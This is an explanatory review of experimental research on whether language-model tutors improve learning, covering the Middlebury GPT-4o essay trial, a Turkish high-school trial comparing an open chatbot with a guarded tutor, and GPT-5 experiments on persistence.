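# Language Models as Tutors: When Guided Explanation and Pair Programming Improve Learning

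## What a learning trial measures, and how tutoring works

Language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and write prose or code. Students ask them to explain a chapter, check a proof or draft an essay, and programmers ask them to write code and explain how it works. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. People of college age account for almost half of the traffic, and over a quarter of their messages relate to learning. These users have an open chatbot, a language model in its standard form that can give a full answer to anyone who asks. Some schools and companies instead offer a guarded tutor, a language model instructed to give hints, ask questions and withhold full answers.

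Students who work with an open chatbot tend to hand in better work, but that work is no longer good evidence of what they know. In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Some students could use any language model they liked and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o open on their screens. The others could read and search the web but not use a language model. Graders who did not know which students had access gave higher marks to essays from the group with access. A detection program also flagged 22 percentage points more of that group's text as AI-generated than of the other group's. Nobody could tell from the marks alone how much the students had learned and how much a language model had written.

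### Performance and learning

Psychologists have distinguished performance from learning for decades. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) defines performance as what we can observe and measure during instruction. Learning is the more or less permanent change in knowledge or understanding that instruction aims to produce, and we have to infer it. Learning can occur without showing in performance. When an experimenter adds a reward to a maze that animals have been wandering with no apparent aim, their behavior shows that they had already learned a good deal about it. More important for language models, scores can rise during a practice session even though little remains when the learner meets the material later or in another setting.

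Assisted performance is how well a learner does while the model is available. To measure learning, researchers take the model away and set an unaided test. An unaided test set days or weeks after the study session is a retention test. A test can also measure transfer if it contains problems of a kind the learner has not practised. A student can do well on one measure and badly on another. Cramming, for instance, often produces a good mark the next morning but a poor one a month later.

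At Middlebury, students who had been given access to a language model scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's average of 56.3% on five multiple-choice questions straight after the session. A week later, they scored 3.9 points above the control average of 50.0% on ten unannounced questions. That day, everyone also wrote a second essay, without a model or notes, on a different question about the same topic, which partly tests transfer. The group that had been given access again got somewhat better marks, and this time the detector found practically no difference between the groups in AI-generated text.

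Few researchers collect evidence of this kind. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies of conversational tutors built on language models. Ten measured how much human students learned, and only one of those tested transfer or delayed retention. These counts are not a failure rate, since many of the other studies did not set out to show learning. But for 49 of the 88, the strongest evidence was a judgement of how well the tutor's replies followed good teaching practice, and a reply can be judged good teaching without helping a student learn.

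An unaided test also needs supervision. Even with two proctors in each room, Middlebury students who had been given AI access broke the rules on the first test more often than the control group. Contractor and Reyes estimate that these violations account for 17% to 22% of the immediate gain, and when they excluded every student who admitted to one, the gain fell by nearly half. Neither the proctors nor the students reported any violations at the second session a week later, so the smaller gain measured then is more reliable in this respect.

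### Offers, users and control groups

Students who choose to use a chatbot differ from students who do not. They may be more curious or further behind, and either difference would distort a comparison of their grades. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people, classes or schools to conditions at random, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance. A trial at Middlebury randomly assigned each student to one of two parallel computer labs, then randomly chose which lab would have access to the chatbot. The two groups had similar average college grades, 3.67 and 3.69.

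Random assignment determined which students could use a language model, but only about 70% of those allowed to use one did so. Averaging over everyone who was allowed gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of offering the tool. Comparing only the users with the control group would reintroduce the self-selection that randomization removed. To estimate the effect of actual use, researchers instead keep all the students in the analysis and, in essence, divide the intention-to-treat effect by the share of people whose behaviour the offer changed. Here 7.2 points divided by 0.7 is a little over 10, and Contractor and Reyes report 10.4. The division assumes that permission had no effect on students who didn't use a model.

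A college can permit a tool but cannot force anyone to use it, so the smaller figure, the intention-to-treat effect, is the useful one for a college. It depends partly on take-up (how many learners use the tool, how often and for what), so an excellent tutor that hardly any student opens will have an intention-to-treat effect close to zero.

A trial's result also depends on what the comparison group was doing. *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) gives an example from preschools. In early evaluations of the Perry Preschool Project in the United States, nearly all the control children stayed at home with a guardian. When researchers later evaluated Head Start, a national programme, most of the control children attended another centre, which is part of the reason Head Start's effects look smaller. Comparison groups vary just as much in trials of language models.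 Researchers have compared the models with active-learning classes in a college physics course, with pre-written hints and human tutors on a school mathematics platform, and with plain note-taking. One team compared a tutor that chose each student's next problem with a version that gave problems in a fixed sequence. Comparing a tool with ordinary study or a textbook tests whether the tool is worth having. If a trial instead compares two versions of the tool, it isolates the effect of one feature, and the difference may be small even if both versions teach a great deal.

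Study time is easier to overlook. In many trials students decide how long to work, and a chatbot can shorten the work, so the measured effect combines how much students learn per minute with how many minutes they study. Contractor and Reyes capped the session at 35 minutes, and both groups used nearly all of it, so their result is about learning per minute. It doesn't show what happens at home, where a student who finishes the essay in ten minutes can stop.

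### Effect sizes and two yardsticks

Trials use different tests, so five points on one cannot stand beside five points on another. Researchers convert the gap into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread within a group:

effect size = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) ÷ SD

In an invented trial of ten students, the five in the control group score 50, 50, 60, 70 and 70 on an unaided test, an average of 60. Their distances from the average are 10, 10, 0, 10 and 10, and the squares of these distances add up to 400. Dividing 400 by 4, one less than the number of students in the control group, gives 100, and the square root of 100 is the standard deviation (SD), 10 points. The five students with a tutor score 54, 55, 62, 72 and 72, an average of 63. That is 3 points above the control group, or 0.3 SD. If the control students had instead scored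 40, 40, 60, 80 and 80, their average would still be 60, but the SD would be 20 points and the same 3-point difference would be 0.15 SD.

So the effect size depends on the mix of students as well as on the tool. Kraft reports that an intensive tutoring programme in Chicago high schools had an effect of 0.23 SD measured against the spread of scores in its own control group, and 0.19 SD measured against the national spread. An effect of 0.23 SD would move a student from the middle of the control group to about its 59th percentile.

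Ten students are also far too few to rule out luck. The usual check is a p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the tool did nothing. At Middlebury, the gain on the immediate test was 0.28 SD with a p-value of 0.021, or about two times in a hundred. On the test a week later, the gain was 0.21 SD with a p-value of 0.068. By convention, researchers want a p-value below 0.05, so the evidence that the gain lasted is weaker than the evidence that it occurred.

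Contractor and Reyes compare the 0.28 SD effect with two benchmarks. The first is Kraft's median of 0.10 SD, across 1,942 effects from 747 randomised trials of education programmes with standardised tests. Kraft proposes calling effects of 0.20 SD or more large. The older convention, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen drew from a handful of small laboratory experiments, counts 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023) finds that 36% of effects in such trials are below 0.05 SD. The second benchmark is structured human tutoring. *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) pooled 89 randomised trials and found an effect of 0.29 SD, with the largest effects for programmes that use teachers or teaching assistants, run at least three days a week and take place during school hours.

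Half an hour with GPT-4o had about as large a measured effect as a human tutoring programme, but the two results are much less comparable than they look. The Middlebury test had five questions, all on the topic students had just studied. Kraft reports that tests researchers design around a lesson often show effects two to four times larger than broad state tests do. The control students at Middlebury gained 1.02 SD from a single session without a language model, whereas by fifth grade American children gain about 0.40 SD or less in a school year. An SD on a short quiz about carbon capture is a different amount of learning from an SD on a state mathematics test. The two benchmarks suit trials that run for months and end in a broad exam, but they exaggerate the tool's effect in brief laboratory studies.

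The average effect of tutoring, often used as a yardstick, depends on which trials are counted. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) found an average of 0.42 SD across 265 trials. Among programmes in the United States assessed with independent standardised tests, the average was 0.21 SD for those with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. Enthusiasts for tutoring by computer often quote the 2 SD that Benjamin Bloom reported in 1984. That figure came from small experiments in which children had three or four weeks of tutoring in probability or cartography and then took a test on it. No large programme has come close to 2 SD.

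### What a good tutor does

A competent tutor works out what the student already understands and prompts the student to take the next step. The tutor explains when the student cannot get there alone, then checks that the student can now do it. The hard part is deciding how much help to give. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a study of young children learning to assemble a puzzle, where children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors showed the child the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, and the researchers called the result "disastrous". In another study, of college students reading about the heart with a tutor, students who took more part in the conversation scored higher on a later test. This is a correlation, and more able students may talk more.

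Researchers who built computer tutors before language models named this problem the assistance dilemma. With too little help, a student can spend an hour stuck on a step that one sentence would have cleared up, but too much help removes the practice that the exercise was for. College students learning the programming language LISP worked faster when their tutoring program corrected each step at once, but a student who gets an instant correction never sees where the wrong step would have led. Moderate amounts of help, such as alternating problems with worked examples (problems shown with their full solutions), have often worked best in experiments, but no one has a general rule for when to give help and when to hold it back. An open chatbot will usually just give the full answer because, as Adak and colleagues point out, it is trained to be correct.

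Memory research gives tutors a reason to err towards holding back help. Bjork and Bjork distinguish how easily a person can recall something now (retrieval strength) from how firmly it is connected to the other things they know (storage strength). Performance reflects only retrieval strength. The conditions that raise retrieval strength fastest are poor at building storage strength, and practising something that is already easy to recall adds little or nothing. Bjork and Bjork therefore recommend what they call desirable difficulties: spacing out study sessions, mixing topics, varying the conditions of practice, and testing oneself instead of rereading. In one experiment, students learned formulas for the volumes of different solids, either one type at a time or mixed together. A week later, the mixed group solved 63% of new problems and the other group solved 20%. People also learn more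 from producing an answer than from being given one. Bjork and Bjork warn that when you look up something you could have worked out, you "rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity".

Learners are bad at noticing any of this. People who practised keystroke patterns one at a time were markedly overconfident about the next day's test, while people who mixed the patterns predicted their scores closely. A student's feeling of having understood is therefore weak evidence of how well a tutor teaches. Difficulty helps only when it makes the learner retrieve or construct something. A beginner who lacks the background to do that gets nothing from it, which is a reason to offer explanation.

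Chi and Wylie (2014), in *The ICAP Framework*, rank study by what the student visibly does. Passive study is only reading or listening. Active study means handling the material, such as by underlining it or copying out steps. In constructive study, the student produces something that was not in the material, such as a diagram, a question or a self-explanation (stating in one's own words why each step of a solution holds). In interactive study, two partners do this through dialogue, taking frequent turns. Chi and Wylie predict that learning rises from each mode to the next. In a test on materials science, different groups of students read a passage, highlighted it, interpreted a graph alone or interpreted it with a partner, and scores improved by roughly 8% to 10% with each step up. The groups with the graph never saw the passage, so the material differed as well as the mode of study.

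On Chi and Wylie's definition, a computer can be a partner in a dialogue if its replies bear on the content, but the student's contributions have to qualify too. A student who only types "yes" or "sure" between a chatbot's paragraphs, as some at Middlebury did, counts as active at best, even if the exchange looks lively. The same framework helps explain why tutors' prompts work. "What else?" or a half-finished sentence requires the student to supply some content, while a yes-or-no question does not.

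The Middlebury results only partly fit this ranking. Students with access spent about 5 percentage points less of their time writing, the most clearly constructive part of the assignment, and about 4 points more reading and searching, yet they scored higher on the tests. But asking questions also counts as constructive, and 56% of them had asked GPT-4o to explain a concept.

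## Two opposite effects: the model as tutor and the model as substitute

An open chatbot can explain a topic to a student, and it can also write the student's essay. These uses should have opposite effects on learning, because a good explanation helps the student learn more from studying and a finished essay removes much of the reason to study. Contractor and Reyes expected the harm to outweigh the benefit. In the plan they wrote for the Middlebury experiment in April 2025, they predicted that students with GPT-4o would hand in better essays but score below the control group on the unaided test. They expected the same group to do worse on both the test and the essay a week later. They reasoned that people remember answers better when they produce them than when they read them.

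The essays did get better marks, but none of the predicted harm appeared. Students with access scored higher on both unaided tests, by 0.28 SD and then 0.21 SD. Reyes told the Addison Independent, a local newspaper, that the findings surprised the team (*Research at Middlebury reveals nuanced story about AI use*, 2026).

### How firm the gain is

The plan also explains why the evidence for a lasting gain is weak. With about 200 students, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or more. It would miss a true effect of 0.2 SD more often than detect it, so the uncertain result on the later test is not evidence that the gain disappeared.

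Contractor and Reyes (2026) have revised their estimate of the effect on the immediate test only slightly, from 0.25 SD in a March draft to 0.27 SD in July and 0.28 SD in October. These figures are somewhat above the average of 0.19 SD that they calculate from 14 other trials. Other results changed more. The estimated gain after a week fell from 5.1 percentage points in July to 3.9 in October, and the effect on the first essay, described as small and imprecise in July, is 0.34 SD in October. The October paper puts the effect on the unaided second essay at 0.24 SD (p = 0.083). The largest improvement on that essay was in the use of evidence and examples, at 0.35 SD, which is encouraging because a student without notes can only cite evidence she remembers. These marks average the scores of human graders with those of a language model, Claude Fable 5.1.

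Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking explains 17% to 22% of the 7.2-point gain on the immediate test. The share of students whom proctors caught breaking the rules was 5.6 percentage points higher among those with access than in the control group, and the students they caught scored 22.1 points above the rest. Multiplying the two gives 1.2 points, or 17% of the gain. The same calculation with students' own admissions gives 1.6 points, or 22%. Both figures assume that cheating caused the whole difference in scores between rule-breakers and other students. If the rule-breakers would otherwise have scored below average, cheating explains more of the gain than they estimate.

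### Augmentation and automation

An average gain can hide students who did worse. Contractor and Reyes therefore used the ChatGPT logs to sort students by what they had asked for. In augmentation, the student works with the language model, for example by asking for an explanation or comments on a draft. In automation, the language model does the work. One automation user pasted in the essay question, received a complete essay of about 500 words, edited it lightly and asked for a word count. This is delegation, which means having a language model produce work the learner was meant to produce.

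A research assistant read the logs and counted 46 augmentation users, 7 automation users and 20 mixed users, who did both. Another 32 students had access but never opened the account. The table gives each group's average difference from the control group in standard deviations. Students could use GPT-4o only while they wrote the first essay.

| Type of use | Students | First test | First essay | Test a week later | Essay a week later |
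|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 46 | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Mixed | 20 | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Automation | 7 | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Automation users handed in by far the best first essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. The drop of 1.64 SD in their essay marks is statistically significant (p = 0.023), but it is weak evidence about learning. A detection program flagged 86% of the text in their first essays as AI-generated, so the high marks were mostly due to GPT-4o, and they wrote the second essay without it. Lost learning would have to show up on the later test, but seven students are too few to tell whether it did. The estimate of −0.24 SD is compatible with a true difference between about −1.0 and +0.5 SD. The October figure of −0.14 SD is also too small to support the Addison Independent's report that automation users did "much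 worse" on the second essay.

The comparison is descriptive in any case. Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned access to GPT-4o, but the students chose how to use it, and the groups differed before they started. Automation users answered 43% of the baseline test questions correctly, compared with 27% for augmentation users. Five of the seven automation users were men, compared with about a quarter of the augmentation users. The April plan for analyzing types of use was only to look for correlations with results.

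The labels are also less reliable than they look in the table. Of the students who used GPT-4o, 32% counted as automation users in the July draft and 9% in the October draft. When Contractor and Reyes had a language model classify the same conversations, it counted 18 automation users instead of 7. Some conversations are hard to classify. Contractor and Reyes's example of augmentation is a student who asked GPT-4o for the main technical challenges of CRISPR, then which one to address first, then what approaches looked promising. One of the two essay questions on CRISPR asked for almost exactly those things in that order. The student wrote the essay, but GPT-4o had supplied much of the analysis the question was meant to draw out.

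Still, the distinction has support beyond these seven students. Contractor and Reyes count six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards augmentation, and the steering raised later test scores in four. David Deming, an economist who read more than 75 studies of AI in education, makes much the same distinction in *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), between students who think first and students who let AI think for them.

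### What students believed

After the second test, Contractor and Reyes also asked each student to estimate how many questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. Students in the control group thought that GPT-4o would have raised their score by 25.5 percentage points, while the measured effect was 3.9 points. Students with access estimated their own gain at 3.0 points.

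Access was assigned at random, so it probably caused this difference in beliefs. Half an hour with the tool seems to have removed most of the overconfidence, but students' estimates were still inaccurate. The group with access still thought that other students in their position had gained 11.2 points, and both groups guessed their own scores at about 37% or 38% when the true average was 51%. Students who learned more with GPT-4o also did not notice that they had. On a scale from 0 to 10, the control group's rating of its own knowledge rose from 1.6 to 4.8 over the first session, and the group with access reported almost the same rise even though it scored higher on the test.

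The students did know that the type of use matters. Contractor and Reyes asked them to explain in their own words how generative AI affects learning in college. In 55% of the answers the researchers could classify, students wrote that the effect depends on how AI is used. The benefit they mentioned most was explanation, in 40% of answers, and the harm they mentioned most was taking shortcuts, in 43%.

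Knowing this did not keep students from taking shortcuts. In the logs, 29% of the students with access asked GPT-4o to draft text, but only 17% reported doing so in the survey. This underreporting is a reason for caution about surveys of AI use, including an earlier one at Middlebury in which most students described their use as augmentation. However, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, checked that survey against its own data on users with Middlebury email addresses and found that most of them asked for technical explanations.

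### How the same tool can add to learning and subtract from it

Why would students who know that delegation costs them learning do it anyway, and how can a class gain on average if some of them do? Contractor and Reyes answer with a small set of equations. A student divides effort between research (r), which means reading and searching, and writing (w), which includes drafting, editing and taking notes. Both kinds of effort add to knowledge (K). Writing also produces the essay, and the quality of the essay (Q) depends partly on what the student knows:

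K = a·r + b·w

Q = w + f·K

Here a and b are the knowledge gained from a unit of research and a unit of writing, and f is how much of the student's knowledge shows in the essay. The student values a unit of knowledge at k and a unit of essay quality at q. Effort reduces the student's payoff by (r² + w²) / 2u, so each extra unit of research or writing reduces it by more than the one before, and a larger u makes the reduction smaller.

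The equations are easiest to follow with all six of these parameters set to 1, as in Contractor and Reyes's own illustration. A unit of research then produces one unit of knowledge, which is worth 1 to the student for its own sake and 1 for improving the essay, or 2 in all. The cost of one more unit of research equals the amount already done, so the student stops at r = 2. A unit of writing is worth 3 because it also improves the essay directly, so w = 3. Knowledge without AI is 2 + 3 = 5.

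A language model that works as a tutor raises the return to research from a to a + t, because the student can ask about whatever she doesn't understand. If t = 0.5, each unit of research now produces 1.5 units of knowledge, which are worth 3 to her, so she increases her research, r, to 3. Writing stays at 3, so her knowledge is 1.5 × 3 + 3 = 7.5.

Suppose instead that she has the same tutor but hands in an essay that the language model wrote. Nothing she learns or writes can change her mark, so her only reason to make an effort is that she values knowledge for itself. Research falls to 1.5. Writing falls to 1, since she may still take some notes. Her knowledge is 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 3.25, less than the 5 she would have had with no AI.

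With the parameters put back, and with m equal to 1 for a student who delegates and 0 for one who writes, the change in knowledge from having AI is:

change in K = u(k + f·q)[(a + t)² − a²] − m·u·q[b + f(a² + b²)] − m·u·f·q[(a + t)² − a²]

The first term is the gain from tutoring for a student who writes her own essay. It grows with the square of the return to research because tutoring makes each unit of research more productive, and the student responds by doing more research. With t = 0.5 and everything else equal to 1, the term equals 2.5.

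The middle term is the learning that delegation displaces. In the example it is 3 for any value of t. It is large because 3 of the 5 units that the student learned without AI came from trying to write a good essay. Contractor and Reyes likewise argue that before AI, college students who cared only about their grades still learned, because they couldn't get a good grade without reading and writing.

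The last term is the part of the tutoring gain that a delegating student gives up. She understands the explanations as well as anyone, but what she learns no longer improves the essay, so she asks for fewer, which subtracts 1.25. The three terms add up to 2.5 − 3 − 1.25 = −1.75, which takes her from 5 to 3.25.

A student who delegates her essay breaks even only at t = 1, when the tutor doubles the return to research. She then ends up with 5 units, the same as without AI, while a student who has the same tutor but writes her own essay ends up with 11. This gap widens as the tutor improves.

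In a class where t = 0.5, each student who writes gains 2.5 and each who delegates loses 1.75. If the share of students who delegate is fixed, the average gain is zero when that share is 2.5 / 4.25, or about 59%. Above that, the class learns less on average than it would without AI. A difference in this share is one way to reconcile the Middlebury gain with a trial in Turkish high schools, in which students who practised with an open version of GPT-4 did worse on the exam than students without it. The 59% depends entirely on the invented values, and in a real class the share would not stay fixed, because a better tutor changes who delegates.

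The equations fit several of the Middlebury results. In the equations, writing takes 60% of the student's effort without AI, 50% with a tutor and 40% when she delegates. Students with access to AI did move some of their time from writing to reading and searching. They also enjoyed the session slightly more (0.58 points on a scale from 0 to 10, p = 0.063), which is consistent with AI making the task easier or more rewarding. But Contractor and Reyes wrote the equations to organise results they already had, so the fit is only weak evidence for the equations.

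The equations fit mixed users less well because they allow a student to delegate only the whole essay or none of it. The 20 mixed users had GPT-4o explain some things and write others, and they scored higher on the first test than any other group. Their lead could be due to chance, since the group was so small, or having a draft to revise may teach students something that the equations leave out. A smaller discrepancy is that augmentation users' extra knowledge should have improved their first essay but barely did.

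### When a student chooses to delegate

In these equations, a student delegates an essay to the AI when the mark it would earn and the free time she would gain are worth more than writing the essay herself. The value of writing it herself is the knowledge she would gain plus the mark she would earn, minus the extra effort.

If the student with t = 0.5 and everything else at 1 delegates, she gives up 7.5 − 3.25 = 4.25 units of knowledge. She also gives up her own essay, which is worth 3.125 to her after subtracting the extra effort. So she delegates if the quality of the AI-written essay plus the value of her free time is at least 7.375. Even if she places no value on her free time, she will hand in an AI-written essay of quality 7.375 instead of writing one of quality 10.5, because it spares her the work. If her free time is worth 3, an AI-written essay of quality 4.4 is enough.

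The threshold rises with the value she places on knowledge. If k is 2 instead of 1, the AI-written essay and the free time together must be worth 11.6 before she delegates. Interest in the subject, a supervised exam, and a career that will use the skill all raise k. The Middlebury experiment also raised it by giving students a lottery ticket for each correct test answer as well as for each point on the essay, and 30 tickets won $100. Students have less reason to learn from a homework essay with no test afterward, so more of them may delegate at home than did in the lab.

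Contractor and Reyes say grade inflation works against learning here because it weakens the link between effort and grades. Reyes told the Addison Independent that when nearly everyone has a high average, students have to distinguish themselves through activities outside their courses, and they may find the time by having AI do their coursework.

Better language models raise t, which makes delegation less attractive. With no tutoring gain, the threshold in the example would be 5.5 instead of 7.375. But better models also write better essays, which makes delegation more attractive. The equations don't determine which effect is larger.

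Davies (2026), in *Course design in the age of AI*, argues that whether AI helps or hinders learning depends on the student's skill. In his mathematical model, a student works through a series of tasks and cares only about what he produces on each one. Working builds skill in proportion to effort, and delegating to AI builds none. Without AI, a teacher would begin with tasks that reward applying a given method, such as differentiating a list of polynomials, and move gradually to tasks that reward choosing a method. When AI can do the early tasks better than a beginner, the beginner delegates them. The teacher then has to make those tasks depend more on skill than would be ideal for learning, and the student finishes the course with less skill than he would have had without AI. If AI also makes a student's own effort more productive, improvements in AI speed up learning for high-skill students,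 who use it to get more from their work, and slow it down for low-skill students, who use it to avoid work.

The evidence from Middlebury on this is mixed. In their July draft, Contractor and Reyes found that gains tended to be larger among students with higher grades and admission-test scores, as Davies would predict. But the students who delegated most knew more about their topic at the start, whether the research assistant or the language model did the labelling. Contractor and Reyes suggest that well-prepared students may get better essays out of GPT-4o. With 7 or 18 students in the group, the pattern could also be chance.

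### What the fixed study time leaves out

The free time in these equations was worth little in the experiment, because students had to stay for at least 50 minutes and those who finished early could only browse the web. Even so, automation users spent about 15% less time than augmentation users, and about 32% less time reading and searching. Students at home have more to gain from finishing early, since they can spend the rest of the evening as they like.

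Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months, during which many started using generative AI. Using it raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by 30%, but within six months scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. These estimates compare changes among students who took up AI with changes over the same months among students who had not, so they are less secure than those from a randomised trial. Randomised evidence points the same way, at least on effort. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, undergraduates whose courses offered an AI tutor participated 0.90 SD less in their courses' online learning system.

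According to Contractor and Reyes's account of the Chinese study, the students who finished their homework fastest bore most of the losses, while AI users did as well on exams as non-users when they spent as long on homework. This would make sense if the losses came from spending less time on homework rather than from AI itself, but the students who kept working could also have been more diligent to begin with. The Middlebury experiment can't separate these explanations, because it held time nearly constant for everyone.

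## Answers on demand: what happens when the help is taken away

The harm that Contractor and Reyes predicted at Middlebury had already appeared at a large high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised trial there in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students and OpenAI's GPT-4. They described it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Students who practised mathematics with an open chatbot got better marks on the practice problems than students without one, but worse marks on an exam straight afterwards.

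### The Turkish mathematics trial

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions each, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, such as combinatorics, and solved an example or two on the board. The students then worked through practice problems and finished with a closed-book exam. Each exam problem had a matching practice problem on nearly the same idea. The practice and the exam both counted towards the students' grades, so they had a reason to try on each.

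The researchers assigned classes to one of three conditions, which differed only during practice. Control classes had their textbooks and notes. In the other two conditions, each student also got a laptop with either an open chatbot or a guarded tutor, depending on the condition. Staff checked that nobody opened any other program. Both tools ran on GPT-4 and looked the same on screen, differing only in their hidden instructions.

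The open chatbot's prompt included the problem the student was working on and told GPT-4 to help the student through it and follow the student's instructions carefully. As a result, a student who asked for the answer usually got one.

The guarded tutor had much longer instructions. GPT-4 was to ask students to show their work so far and describe where they were stuck, and to give no help until they had done both. It was then to give as little information as possible, adding more only if the student kept struggling. A hint could reveal the next step but never the full solution. If a student entered a correct answer without any guidance, GPT-4 was to confirm it and ask for an explanation.

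Teachers at the school also wrote notes for each problem, with correct solutions and the mistakes students were likely to make. In one problem, students must find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Parallel lines have the same slope, here 2/3, so the answer is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. In the notes, the teachers instruct GPT-4 to start by asking a student who has made no progress what they know about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student says the slope is 2, GPT-4 should warn that the equation is not yet in the form that shows the slope.

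The table gives the control classes' average marks. For the other classes, it gives that average plus the tool's estimated effect, adjusted for students' earlier grades, their teacher and the grader.

| Condition during practice | Practice problems | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

In practice, students using the open chatbot scored 48% above the control average, and those using the guarded tutor scored 127% above it. On the exam, students who had practised with the open chatbot scored 17% below the control average, a gap of 5.4 percentage points, or about 0.2 SD. The gap is 3.5 points in a simple, preregistered comparison of averages, and 6.9 points when students who skipped the survey at the start of the study are included. All of these estimates are statistically significant.

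Students with the guarded tutor scored about the same on the exam as the control classes. The margin of error runs from roughly 3 points below the control classes to 2 points above, so a large gain is about as unlikely as a large loss. The result is disappointing for a tool that teachers had prepared problem by problem. Students earned nearly two thirds of the marks with the tutor, but less than a third on similar problems minutes later without it. Both tools also narrowed the spread of marks within classes during practice, but neither detectably affected the spread in the exam.

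### Copied answers

The open chatbot could have done harm by teaching students wrong methods, since GPT-4 made mistakes, or by letting them copy answers and miss the practice. The guarded tutor addressed both problems, because it had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, so comparing the two tools cannot separate these explanations.

Bastani and colleagues measured how often the open chatbot was wrong by sending it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time. It made an error in the method 42% of the time, and 8% of the time it used the right method but made an arithmetic error.

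These mistakes lowered students' scores during practice. Adjusted for problem difficulty, the scores of students with the open chatbot were about 45 percentage points lower on problems where GPT-4 always used a wrong method than on problems where it was always right, and 49 points lower where it always made arithmetic errors. High-school students know arithmetic fairly well, so they should have caught more of the arithmetic errors than the wrong methods if they had been reading the solutions, but they apparently caught few of either.

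A wrong method had no clear effect on scores on the matching exam problem. The estimated effect was 3 points, well within the margin of error, though scores should have been especially low if students had absorbed the method. Students apparently learned about as little from copying a right answer as from copying a wrong one. Arithmetic errors may have carried over slightly, but the evidence is weak.

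The chat logs are also evidence of copying. In the fourth session, 36% of students' first messages about a problem to the open chatbot asked for the answer, and 26% just repeated the question. First messages to the guarded tutor were most often an attempted answer (24%) or a request for help (22%). The share that repeated the question to the guarded tutor fell from 31% in the first session to 13% in the fourth, probably because students had found that it didn't help. Students also spent 13% more time with the guarded tutor than with the open chatbot.

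Current models are far more than 51% accurate on high-school mathematics. Better answers would raise students' marks during practice, but if the harm comes from copying, students would still be skipping the practice they need.

### Fractions and reading with correct answers to hand

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with GPT-5 and 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In the first two, which used fraction problems, the researchers gave GPT-5 the correct solutions in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" got a correct one at once.

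In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, which progressed from a single subtraction such as 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step calculations. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the control group had no help. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem. They earned $2.60 regardless of their score, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated a skip as a decision not to try.

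On the last three problems, the people who had lost access to GPT-5 solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. However, the researchers had dropped everyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who could not do fractions. People in the GPT-5 group who could not do fractions could still pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the GPT-5 group.

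This flaw could account for the entire gap. If both groups started with the same share of people who should have been dropped, about 44 of them were still among the 185 people analysed in the GPT-5 group. If none of those 44 solved any test problems, the other 141 must have solved about 75%, almost the same as the control group. That last assumption is extreme, but it means the first experiment cannot show how large the harm was, or even that there was any.

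Liu and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and corrected it in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers dropped only those who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This removed similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% and 12.9%. This time the control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the three easy problems and disappeared before the test. Losing the sidebar could therefore no longer explain a difference between the groups.

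The third experiment, with 201 people, used reading questions in the style of the SAT, the American college admission test. Each question presented two short texts with different positions, for example on whether photo essays are journalism, and asked how the second author would respond to the first. Participants answered five questions, with or without GPT-5, and then three with no help. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. The table shows the results on the final three questions.

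| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after GPT-5 | Solved, control | Skipped after GPT-5 | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, flawed selection | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repaired | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Correcting for selection cut the gap in fraction problems solved from 17 points to 6 (0.45 SD to 0.20 SD). The smaller gap is still statistically significant (p = 0.019), and it was 7 points among people who had solved all three easy problems. The difference in skipping is no longer significant (p = 0.239). For reading, the differences in solving and skipping are both significant, at 0.42 SD each, but the sample is small and only one question measured initial ability.

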